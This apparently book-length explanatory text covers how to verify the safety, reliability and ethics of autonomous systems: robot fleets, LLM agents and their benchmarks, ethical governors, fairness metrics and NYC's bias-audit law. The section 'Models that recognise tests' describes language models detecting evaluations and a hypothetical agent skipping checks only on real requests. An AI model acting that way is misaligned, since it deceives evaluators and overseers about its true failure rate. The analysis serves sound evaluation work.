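AAAI and UKCRC wanted statistical evidence before deployment, but Waymo collected its best evidence by carrying passengers, so it had to rely on other kinds before its first trip without a driver. In one study, Waymo simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Such studies provide useful evidence about whether the software can avoid crashes caused by human mistakes, but they can't reveal mistakes that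 only a machine would make.

Waymo also cites a RAND modelling study that compared releasing driverless cars early with waiting for better ones, and found that early release could prevent more harm. One modelled case was a car only slightly safer than human drivers. To use this argument, a company needs evidence that its car is at least that safe, and it doesn't have that evidence before release.

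The practical answer is to start with a few machines and add more as they accumulate missions without a mishap. Strigini (2025) shows why this helps even when the analysis before release was thorough. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the probability of a mishap on each mission is 10⁻⁷, but think it could be 10⁻² if their analysis is wrong. Their overall probability of a mishap is then about 10⁻³, and, as with the camera's ten misses in a row, nearly all of it comes from the chance that they are wrong. After 1,000 missions without a mishap, the overall probability falls to at most about 4 in 100,000, whatever the mishap probability would be if the analysis were wrong.

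Bishop and colleagues turned this idea into a rule for how fast a fleet may grow. They start with a degree of belief that the system has no dangerous design fault, and allow for any failure rate if it has one. They then calculate the *confidence horizon*, the amount of further operation that is safe to allow. If the hospital is 92% sure that its robot has no such fault, then after any period without a mishap it can be 95% confident of getting through five times as much operation without one. A year with one robot justifies 60 more robot-months, which could be one robot for five years or ten robots for six months. If the hospital is initially 82% sure, the horizon is only as long as the past record, and at 50% it is a fifth as long.

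In calendar time, a growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If a factory adds robots at a constant rate, the total operation after t years grows with t². With a horizon of five times past operation, the number of further years h satisfies

(t + h)² = 6t²

so h is about 1.45t. After one clean year, the hospital's supplier could continue for nearly a year and a half at the same rate of production. If it opened a second factory, the horizon would shrink, and it would have to check that enough remained.

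Nobody can seriously claim a high probability that a car sold to the public has no faults. Bishop and colleagues suggest starting instead from a belief that the accident rate is very low, which gives nearly the same result over short periods. In their example, a company is 80% sure that its car's accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence of no accident during the trial. It may then run one car for a month, three the next month and nine the month after. Those 13 car-months of experience would justify another 39, or about four months with the nine cars.

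The rule limits the risk at each stage but does not show that the finished fleet will meet a target such as the human death rate. It also relies on the same assumptions as the other calculations, and these are least likely to hold in small trials, because one car cannot sample all the roads and weather that a national fleet will encounter. A single mishap caused by the design removes all the confidence, because it shows that the system has a fault. Ordinary statistics can estimate the rate of mishaps once there have been many, but in 2022 Bishop and colleagues had not yet extended their method to cases with only a few.

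## Measuring the reliability of general-purpose AI models and agents

A delivery robot does one job thousands of times, so the hospital can count its failures. Counting is much harder if the hospital also buys a large language model to run the dispatch desk, where it reads messages from the wards, books robots and traces missing parcels. This system is an *agent*, a model that acts through tools (here, the booking software) over many steps. Nobody can list its tasks in advance, because a nurse may type anything. It also has no agreed operational profile, and the mix of requests will change as staff learn what it can do. The 3/n rule for failure-free tests still works for a random sample of requests, but the resulting bound applies only to the mix that the sample came from.

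The same message can also lead to different bookings on different days, because most language models choose each word partly at random. Turning off this randomness does not fully solve the problem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turned it off wherever the models allowed, and agents still succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next. A likely cause is rounding, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a server adds numbers, and that order can change with the server's load.

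Wording matters as well. An agent that responds correctly to "cancel my subscription" may fail on "end my plan".

### Average success, repeated success and the worst wording

*Average accuracy* is the share of all runs that succeed. *Success on all k tries* (pass^k) is the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. The *worst case over variants* is the lowest success rate among versions of a task that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter.

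If a model books a trip correctly 90% of the time and its tries are independent, it has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of getting eight in a row right. Another model might always handle nine kinds of request out of ten and always fail on the tenth. If all ten kinds are equally common, it also averages 90%, but it succeeds on all eight tries for 90% of requests. A hospital would prefer the second model because staff can find out which requests go wrong and give them to a person.

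An average can similarly hide a wording on which a model often fails. A model that always succeeds on three wordings of a request, but only one time in five on a fourth, has an average success rate of 80% and a worst-case rate of 20%.

Even a small error rate per step can make an agent fail most long tasks. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to get 99.99% of steps right. If the 99% agent noticed and repaired nine out of ten errors, it would complete about 90% of the tasks. Testers therefore have to run whole tasks, because the error rate per step doesn't measure how often the agent recovers.

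### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four. Questions within a family share the same logic but differ in details such as names or layout. The Google team ran each question six times on each of 18 models.

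The main score is the probability that 16 runs, four on each of the four questions in a family, are all correct. If five of the six recorded answers to a question are right, four drawn at random from the six will all be right a third of the time, so the question scores one third. The family's score is the product of its questions' scores.

The last column of the table shows what the 16-run score would be if every run had the same, independent chance of success:

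| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 runs | All 16 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |

The five best models average 86% when all 16 runs must succeed, which is well below their single-run scores but far above what independent errors would produce. GPT-6.2 Astra answers most questions either correctly on every run or incorrectly on every run. Its errors on different versions of a question are closer to independent. It answers 97.5% of single versions correctly, so independent errors would give 90.4% for all four versions, and the measured figure is 92.4%. A tester with 16 runs of this model will therefore learn more from 16 versions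 of a question than from 16 repeats. Repeats are more useful for other models. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model answered correctly on some runs and not on others.

Different models also tend to fail on the same version of a question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. Taking a vote among several models would not have helped much there.

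The scores depend on settings that a buyer might not notice. When GPT-6.2 Astra ran with low reasoning effort, which uses less computation, its 16-run score fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. The scores also depend on what counts as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes refused to answer, and its score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if refusals counted as correct. For a dispatch desk, refusals make a model less reliable but are usually safe.

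Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a trial panel had got it wrong, so the exam concentrates on weak spots and the 86% is not an estimate of how often models fail on everyday questions. The figure also doesn't show that models are less consistent than people, because the team did not test people repeatedly. Individual people, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 out of 16 only about 21% of the time. The true rate could be much higher, since a person who understands a question will probably answer it correctly again.

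### Agents that use tools

Humanity's First Exam uses single questions, while the dispatch agent has to take a series of actions. Rabanser and colleagues split the reliability of agents into four parts, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and car engineering. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is how well it handles rewording, broken tools and changed data formats. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks its rules and how much harm that does.

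One consistency score for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)². It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails every task therefore gets a perfect score. This is deliberate, because the score is meant to supplement accuracy, so a buyer has to look at both numbers.

The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks that involved web browsing, files and reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The team ran each task five times, then tried five rewordings, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

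Over those two years, accuracy rose much more than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the others, and all the models remained inconsistent, succeeding at a task on some attempts and failing on others. Most agents performed well when tools failed or formats changed, but many still did worse when instructions were reworded. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

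The agents' stated confidence became more accurate on average, but on the web-browsing tasks they did not get better at giving lower confidence to the tasks they failed. The hospital needs that ability if it wants the dispatch agent to pass doubtful requests to a person. An agent that reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time is well calibrated, but its confidence does not show which requests to check.

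These results are good evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge, but weaker evidence about agents on sale now. Each set of tasks used only one program to connect the models to their tools, and the newest OpenAI model tested, GPT-5.5, came before all the models in the table above. GPT-6.2 Astra's near-identical scores for one try and four tries suggest that consistency has since improved, at least on short questions.

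*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. Averages hide the catastrophic ones, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and score it separately. The safety score still partly hides them, because it is 1 minus the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. An agent that commits the most serious kind of violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that commits a minor violation, with a severity weight of 0.25, on 4% of tasks. The hospital should therefore ask for the number of violations at each level of severity.

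### Sixty-one successes in 100 attempts

Robot tests are slow, so their results often rest on few attempts. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and could keep its notes and code. It then attempted ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 episodes.

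If the episodes were independent, the standard error of that 61% would be

√(0.61 × 0.39 / 100) = 0.049

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed success rate. The Wilson method, which makes a small correction for sample size, gives an interval from 51% to 70%. The runner-up, Claude Fable 5.2, had 43 successes and an interval from about 34% to 53%.

But the successes were clustered by task. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect on the toy piano, the abacus and a conveyor task, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. For estimating how well the model would do at household and industrial tasks in general, the sample size is therefore ten, not 100. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra's other 31 successes were spread evenly over the remaining six tasks, the interval would widen to about 39% to 83%. The first interval is adequate for someone who cares only about these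 ten tasks.

Another reason for caution is that all ten scenes of a task started from the same notes, so one misleading note could spoil all ten. Repeating the practice might give a noticeably different score, and the interval does not include that variation.

Kelly and colleagues handled a similar problem by treating each family of questions as a unit when calculating error bars. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%, plus or minus 4.3 percentage points, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 86.9%, plus or minus 5.2, so the two intervals overlap.

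A robot's test score also reflects the whole set-up, not just the model. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for the purpose.

Physical robots are a harder test than a simulator. The company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra operate two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The success rate more than doubled in that time, which shows how quickly a robot score can go out of date. Artificial Analysis used different tasks, so the gap between 61% and 41% doesn't measure how much the simulator overstates the model's performance.

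Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time, a measure closer to what a buyer needs. On five benchmarks this share rose from 25% to 43% in three months, so the best system still fell short of 80% on more than half the tasks. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the subject.

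### A 96% success rate in a factory

In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At two Mercedes-Benz plants, a humanoid robot using the model picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed. Google reported a 96% success rate but, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line.

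The 96% success rate is useful evidence that the robot can do this job on a real production line, but readers can't calculate its margin of error without the number of attempts. Twenty-four successes in 25 attempts would give a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 99%, while 960 in 1,000 would give 95% to 97%. What counts as an "attempt" matters just as much. If 96% is the rate for a single bracket and errors are independent, all ten brackets in a container would be right only 66% of the time.

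The 96% success rate also does not carry over to other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the same model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. For a hospital that wanted the robot to clean up spills, the 52% would be more informative.

A trial at a Siemens factory in Germany had a less impressive success rate but was reported in more useful detail. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens' Erlangen plant* (2026) reports that the robot worked for over eight hours at 60 moves an hour, with a success rate above 90%. That is at least 480 moves, with fewer than six failures an hour on average. A manager can use these numbers to estimate how often someone would have to step in.

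None of these rates measures safety, because a robot can brush against a worker and still put a bracket in the right place. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that the company's robot models are designed to stop when they detect a person entering their working area, but that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Whether a benchmark measures what its name promises

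A result with a narrow error bar can still be wrong if the test's answer key contains errors. Rabanser and colleagues used airline tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so the team used only the remaining 26. Accuracy was significantly higher on these than on the full set. The agents' confidence also looked more accurate, because a wrong answer key makes an agent appear overconfident when it correctly reports that it solved a task. After removing questions that people found hard from their own draft, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of the remaining 251 families for ambiguity, wrong answers and similar problems.

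*Contamination* means that test questions are in a model's training data. A high score may then reflect memory instead of skill. Agents with web access can also look up the answers. To guard against this, Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 new questions and published only 112 of them. This protection is incomplete because testers must send the private questions to the developers' servers to run the test, and trust the developers not to train on them.

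Comparing scores on public and hidden tasks can reveal contamination. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that scores on the two sets differed by 2.7 points on average. The rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.87, so about 93% of pairs of models were in the same order on both sets. This is fairly good evidence that memorised answers did not decide the ranking. A ranking can also be stable when individual results are not. In the same benchmark, only 79% of single test runs gave the same verdict in all three repetitions, but the average scores from different repetitions agreed almost perfectly. The hospital can therefore use such a benchmark to help choose between suppliers, but not to predict whether a particular booking will work.

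A clean benchmark may still measure abilities that a deployment doesn't need. About 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam came from misreading images, which hardly matters for a dispatch desk that handles text. The hospital also can't rely on its staff to judge which requests a model will find difficult, because human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64 across the exam's categories. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found counting objects easy, though it was among the models' least accurate categories.

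The hospital should build tests from its own work, using real messages from the wards, the actual booking software, and the misspellings and outages that staff deal with. Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating such variations automatically so that the test cases aren't fixed. When they reworded the instructions, they found weaknesses that repeated runs of the original wording would have missed.

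### Models that recognise tests

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. Laboratory measurements could therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, because test requests often look artificial.

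Models have shown signs of recognizing tests since at least 2024, when Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus could find one sentence about pizza toppings in a large collection of unrelated documents. The model found it and added that somebody might have inserted the sentence as a joke or to test its attention. Such a remark doesn't prove that the model would have acted differently if it hadn't suspected a test. A model can also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, so the absence of such remarks proves little.

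This could greatly distort a measured failure rate. Suppose the dispatch agent skips a required identity check on 1% of requests that look real to it, and never on requests that look like tests. If it recognises 90% of test requests, testers who send 1,000 will see about one failure and estimate a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate.

More realistic tests reduce this problem. The hospital can go further by letting the agent process real requests while a person still makes the bookings, so that the messages contain no artificial clues. But the agent's proposed bookings have no effect, so the trial will not show how it reacts to the consequences of its mistakes, such as a robot sent to the wrong ward.

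## Ethical compliance as something to be checked

Suppose the hospital wants its delivery robot to treat wheelchair users fairly, and writes a rule that the camera network may miss them no more often than it misses people on foot. Someone who then says that the robot complies with the hospital's ethics could be making any of three claims:

1. *The robot follows the rule.* The network's miss rate is no higher for wheelchair users.
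2. *The rule captures the norm.* It may not, because a robot that detects wheelchair users just as often could still pass much closer to them.
3. *The norm is right.* Wheelchair users can't easily step aside, so perhaps fairness requires the robot to detect them better than other people.

Only the first claim can be verified in the strict sense. Checking the second is validation, which needs people who know the wards. The third is a moral question that cannot be answered by measuring the robot. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, similarly distinguish between showing that a program applies its ethical rules correctly and showing that somebody chose the right rules.

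### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built an "ethical governor" for a simulated armed drone. Dennis and Fisher (2018) write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that it is generally credited as the first machine to reason explicitly about ethics. The governor sits between the drone's control software and its weapons. When the software proposes to fire, the governor turns the sensor data into statements such as "the target is near a hospital". It blocks any shot that no order requires, or that breaks a prohibition taken from the laws of war or the mission's orders. Otherwise it looks for the weapon and release point that will destroy the target with the least harm to others, and still blocks the shot if that harm is too great.

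In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as protected cultural property. In another, the governor chose a release point that spared a hospital and an apartment building but might kill the people in a taxi. It allowed this because a table of made-up values permitted a low level of collateral damage for a target of that importance. The governor applied the table correctly, so an objection to the possible deaths in the taxi is an objection to the table's values.

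### Proving that an agent picks the least bad plan

Two simulations can't show that a governor always follows its rules. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) used model checking to prove that an agent flying an unmanned aircraft picks the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs". *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by the same four authors, shows how this works on a small example.

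The aircraft is cruising when another one flies straight at it. The rules of the air tell it to turn right, but the intruder keeps coming. The agent now has no lawful plan left, so it asks a planner for others. The planner returns three plans, each with a list of the principles it might break. A higher rank means a more serious violation:

| Plan | Principles it might break, with their ranks |
|---|---|
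| Turn left | Turn right to avoid a collision (2) |
| Return to base | Do not collide with aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | Stay above 500 feet (2); do not collide with objects on the ground (3); do not collide with aircraft (4) |

The agent compares the most serious violations first, so it tries turning left. If that fails, it returns to base rather than making an emergency landing, which carries the same worst risk as returning to base, plus two others.

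For the proof, the team let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment and let each plan succeed or fail, so the model checker could explore every order in which the agent might try the plans. It proved that whenever the agent's chosen plan breaks a principle, every plan it has not yet tried breaks one at least as serious. The team proved one such property for each of the four principles, and each proof covered 54 states and took less than half a minute.

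The proof assumes that the lists of broken principles are correct and complete, because the team had no working planner and wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario. It also assumes that the agent knows its phase of flight and that its sensors report the intruder correctly. The theorem is only about the lists, so it would still be true if turning left would take the aircraft into a hillside that the planner had overlooked.

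The ranking is also an assumption. In another of the paper's examples, an aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. The text gives the worst rank, 4, to hitting a manned aircraft and the mildest, 1, to damaging the aircraft itself, but the printed program reverses these numbers. Under the paper's selection rule, an agent running the printed version would continue straight into the manned aircraft, and a model checker could prove that it had followed its ranking. The paper reports that the agent turned off the runway, so the reversal is probably a misprint, but a proof that an agent follows its rules can't catch this kind of mistake.

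A correct choice doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a robot that simulates the results of each possible action and picks the one that is least bad for people. Two people on a grid of 25 squares might walk into a hole, and the robot could divert them by getting in their way. The team proved that the robot always reached its own goal. They could not prove that nobody fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. They could prove only that if the robot believed a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it never later found that person in the hole. In earlier experiments with physical robots, a rescuer faced with two robots standing in for people saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

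### The smart home that would not evacuate

Engineers can check whether a ranking is right by describing situations in which people agree on what should happen. Dennis and Fisher recall such a check from the 2016 work, involving an aircraft that was low on fuel and had to land. The model checker tried every combination of available landing sites and confirmed that the aircraft would use a public road only if no empty field was available. Such checks cover only the situations that somebody thought to describe, but people without training in logic can judge the results.

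Some designers would rather have the people affected approve the rules in advance, but Dennis and Fisher argue from experience that approval isn't enough. They programmed a smart home with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence may never be the means to a good one. In the home's program, people's safety had a value of +10 and having the lights on had a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

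When a fire broke out during a simulated night, the home did not evacuate its occupants. They needed light to find their way out, so the lights being on, which counted as a bad consequence, would have been a means to their safety. Evacuating had a total value of +9, but the principle forbids using a bad consequence as a means, however high the total. Each line of the specification looked sensible, and its writers had not noticed the problem. They could not agree on a solution at first, but later leaned towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights being on, which would make the evacuation permissible.

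This is good evidence that people can approve rules without seeing what follows from them. It also shows the value of writing rules in a form a computer can run, since the team found the mistake before there was a real fire.

### Recognising a target

This approach is particularly difficult to apply to weapons because compliance depends on what the machine identifies as a target. AAAI and UKCRC singled out the identification of targets and non-targets as especially hard to verify. Arkin's team called accurate recognition a major assumption of their research, and their simulations supplied the necessary information in advance.

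A calculation shows how much this assumption matters. Imagine an area with 10 fighters and 990 civilians, and a recognition system that labels 99% of each group correctly. It will label about 10 fighters and about 10 civilians as fighters. Even if a governor is proven never to permit an attack on anyone labelled a civilian, about half the people it allows the drone to attack could be civilians.

A better camera would only partly solve this, because a person's legal status is often not visible. A farmer with a rifle may still be a civilian, and it is illegal to attack a soldier who is surrendering. Like "person" for the hospital robot's network, "civilian" has no definition that can be checked against a camera image.

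Later systems move some of the uncertainty into the governor. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines a learned estimate of risk with explicit rules for a robot arm. A proof about the rules would have to assume that the learned estimate is right. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) points out that governors judge actions or short plans one at a time, and proposes keeping a running total of how far a machine departs from acceptable behaviour. The hospital robot might need such a total, because a ten-second wait that is trivial once matters if the same slow patient has to wait on every trip.

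### Two measures of fairness that conflict

Many ethical norms concern how a system treats groups of people, and checking them requires statistics. For example, an outpatient clinic might use a program to predict which patients won't turn up, and double-book the slots of those it flags. A flagged patient who does turn up then has to wait. In this example, the *base rates*, meaning the shares of patients who fail to turn up, are 50% for a district with poor buses and 20% for the rest of the city.

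Two measures of fairness seem reasonable. *Equal predictive value* means that a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups. *Equal error rates* means that both groups have the same *miss rate* (the share of no-shows the program fails to flag) and the same *false-positive rate* (the share of attendees it flags).

Let p be the base rate, v the predictive value and m the miss rate. Out of all patients, the program correctly flags a share p(1 − m). If a share v of all flags is right, there are (1 − v)/v wrong flags for every right one, so the share of patients with a wrong flag is p(1 − m)(1 − v)/v. Dividing this by the share who attend, 1 − p, gives

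false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If v and m are the same in both groups but p is not, the false-positive rates have to differ. With a predictive value of 80% and a miss rate of 20%, the clinic's figures for 1,000 patients from each area are:

| | District with poor buses | Rest of the city |
|---|---|---|
| No-shows | 500 | 200 |
| No-shows flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Attending patients flagged | 100 | 40 |
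| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A reliable patient from the district with poor buses is four times as likely to be double-booked as a reliable patient from elsewhere. The clinic could raise the false-positive rate for the rest of the city to 20% by wrongly flagging 160 attending patients there, but then only half the flags there would be right, and the predictive values would no longer match.

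Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The program's developer replied that a high-risk label had the same predictive value for both groups, and both claims were correct. In data on 6,150 defendants from one Florida county, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If predictive values and miss rates were equal for the two groups, these base rates alone would make the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

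In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. Their conditions are that a given score corresponds to the same probability in each group, and that people with the same outcome get the same average score in each group. These conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The result applies to human judges as well as programs.

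The base rates may be distorted, because data on reoffending usually record arrests. If the police watch one group more closely, more of its offences will appear in the data. A program could satisfy either measure on such data and still be unfair.

### Choosing a measure, or relaxing one

One reply is to choose the measure according to the harm. Suppose a wrongly flagged patient waits 40 minutes longer. Reliable patients from the district with poor buses then wait an extra 8 minutes on average and the others an extra 2, so the clinic has a strong reason to equalise false-positive rates. If the clinic instead offered every flagged patient a free taxi, a wrong flag would harm nobody, and the clinic should worry more about the people it fails to flag. Chouldechova uses the same calculation for prison sentences, and notes that some US courts use risk scores to decide who gets help. This is sensible,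 but somebody still has to decide whose harm matters more. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) leaves that choice to the people with a stake in the decision.

Another reply is that exact equality isn't necessary. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) shows that with a small margin of error, many models can satisfy all three equalities even when base rates differ moderately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets that support this. If the clinic's base rates were 25% and 20%, the false-positive rates would be 6.7% and 5%, a gap that most patients would probably accept. But Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. With base rates of 50% and 20%, a small margin doesn't help the clinic much.

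A program can also satisfy different fairness conditions at different stages. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) adjusts COMPAS so that its scores keep the same meaning in each group and the high-risk labels based on them have equal error rates. The equation implies that those labels have unequal predictive values, so a judge who reads only the label would be misled about one of the groups.

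The most attractive reply is to change the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that equal error rates and equal predictive value can both hold when people's behaviour responds to the rule. The clinic might do more for fairness by paying for a better bus service than by adjusting its program.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and, as *Pramana* (2026) notes, tell candidates about the tool ten business days in advance. Fines start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

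The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule", a convention from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

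The impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool's decisions are right. The clinic's program flags 50% of one group and 20% of the other, a ratio of 0.4, and a program that made no errors would have the same ratio. An employer could reach a ratio of 1 by choosing the best-qualified men and picking the same share of women at random. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study in which rebalancing the data seemed to achieve parity on the usual measures. But a gap of about ten percentage points remained when the researchers used data from audit studies, which compare how employers treat similar applicants from different groups.

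Some tools give scores instead of decisions. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the employer then interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview. *Local Law 144* (2023), a paper on the city's proposed metrics for such scores, also found that the metrics underestimate bias in a range of theoretical examples.

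The law requires audits to cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit need not show how a tool treats disabled applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or also the hiring process around it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also report problems with data and metrics. They sell audit software, but criticizing the law's tests is not an obvious way to promote it.

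Few employers seem to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that play a large enough part in a decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that published nothing is exempt or ignoring the law.

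The city's enforcement agency had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's newsletter (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, where the city had found one. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. The audit is strong evidence of weak enforcement, but it doesn't show whether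 the hiring tools discriminate.

### Testing moral judgement in language models

A language model can respond to moral questions for which nobody wrote a rule. Early tests compared its answers with people's. The ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, has more than 130,000 examples, mostly cases on which people readily agree. A high score shows that a model can predict what people will say about such cases, an ability it could have learned from similar examples on the internet.

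People's ratings of a model's advice are evidence of whether they find it convincing, but they don't show how the model arrived at it. In a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column.

Changing the wording of a question is more revealing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, 2025) asked models and people about the same dilemmas in two forms, so that "yes" meant acting in one and not acting in the other. Most models leaned towards "no" in both, and so reversed their advice when only the wording changed. This bias, which people did not show, probably came from the additional training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The reversal is good evidence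 that those models' answers partly reflected a learned habit, though newer models may have lost it.

Other researchers grade a model's reasoning as well as its verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) has 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria for what a good answer should consider or avoid. Models' scores on mathematics and coding tests did not predict how well they did on MoReBench. A model's written reasons may not be what produced its verdict, so good written reasoning is limited evidence of good judgement.

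Haas and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguish giving appropriate answers from giving them because of the morally relevant facts. They suggest testing models on unusual cases in which a memorised response would be wrong. For example, a man might donate sperm so that his infertile son can have a child. A model that objects because this resembles incest is matching a pattern rather than responding to the facts of the case.

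The hospital can use the same idea without deciding whether a model truly reasons. If two wards want the last free robot, the dispatch agent's choice should change when one request becomes urgent and stay the same when only a patient's name changes. The hospital can use such pairs of requests to test a stated rule and count the failures.

### Ethics as process and accountability

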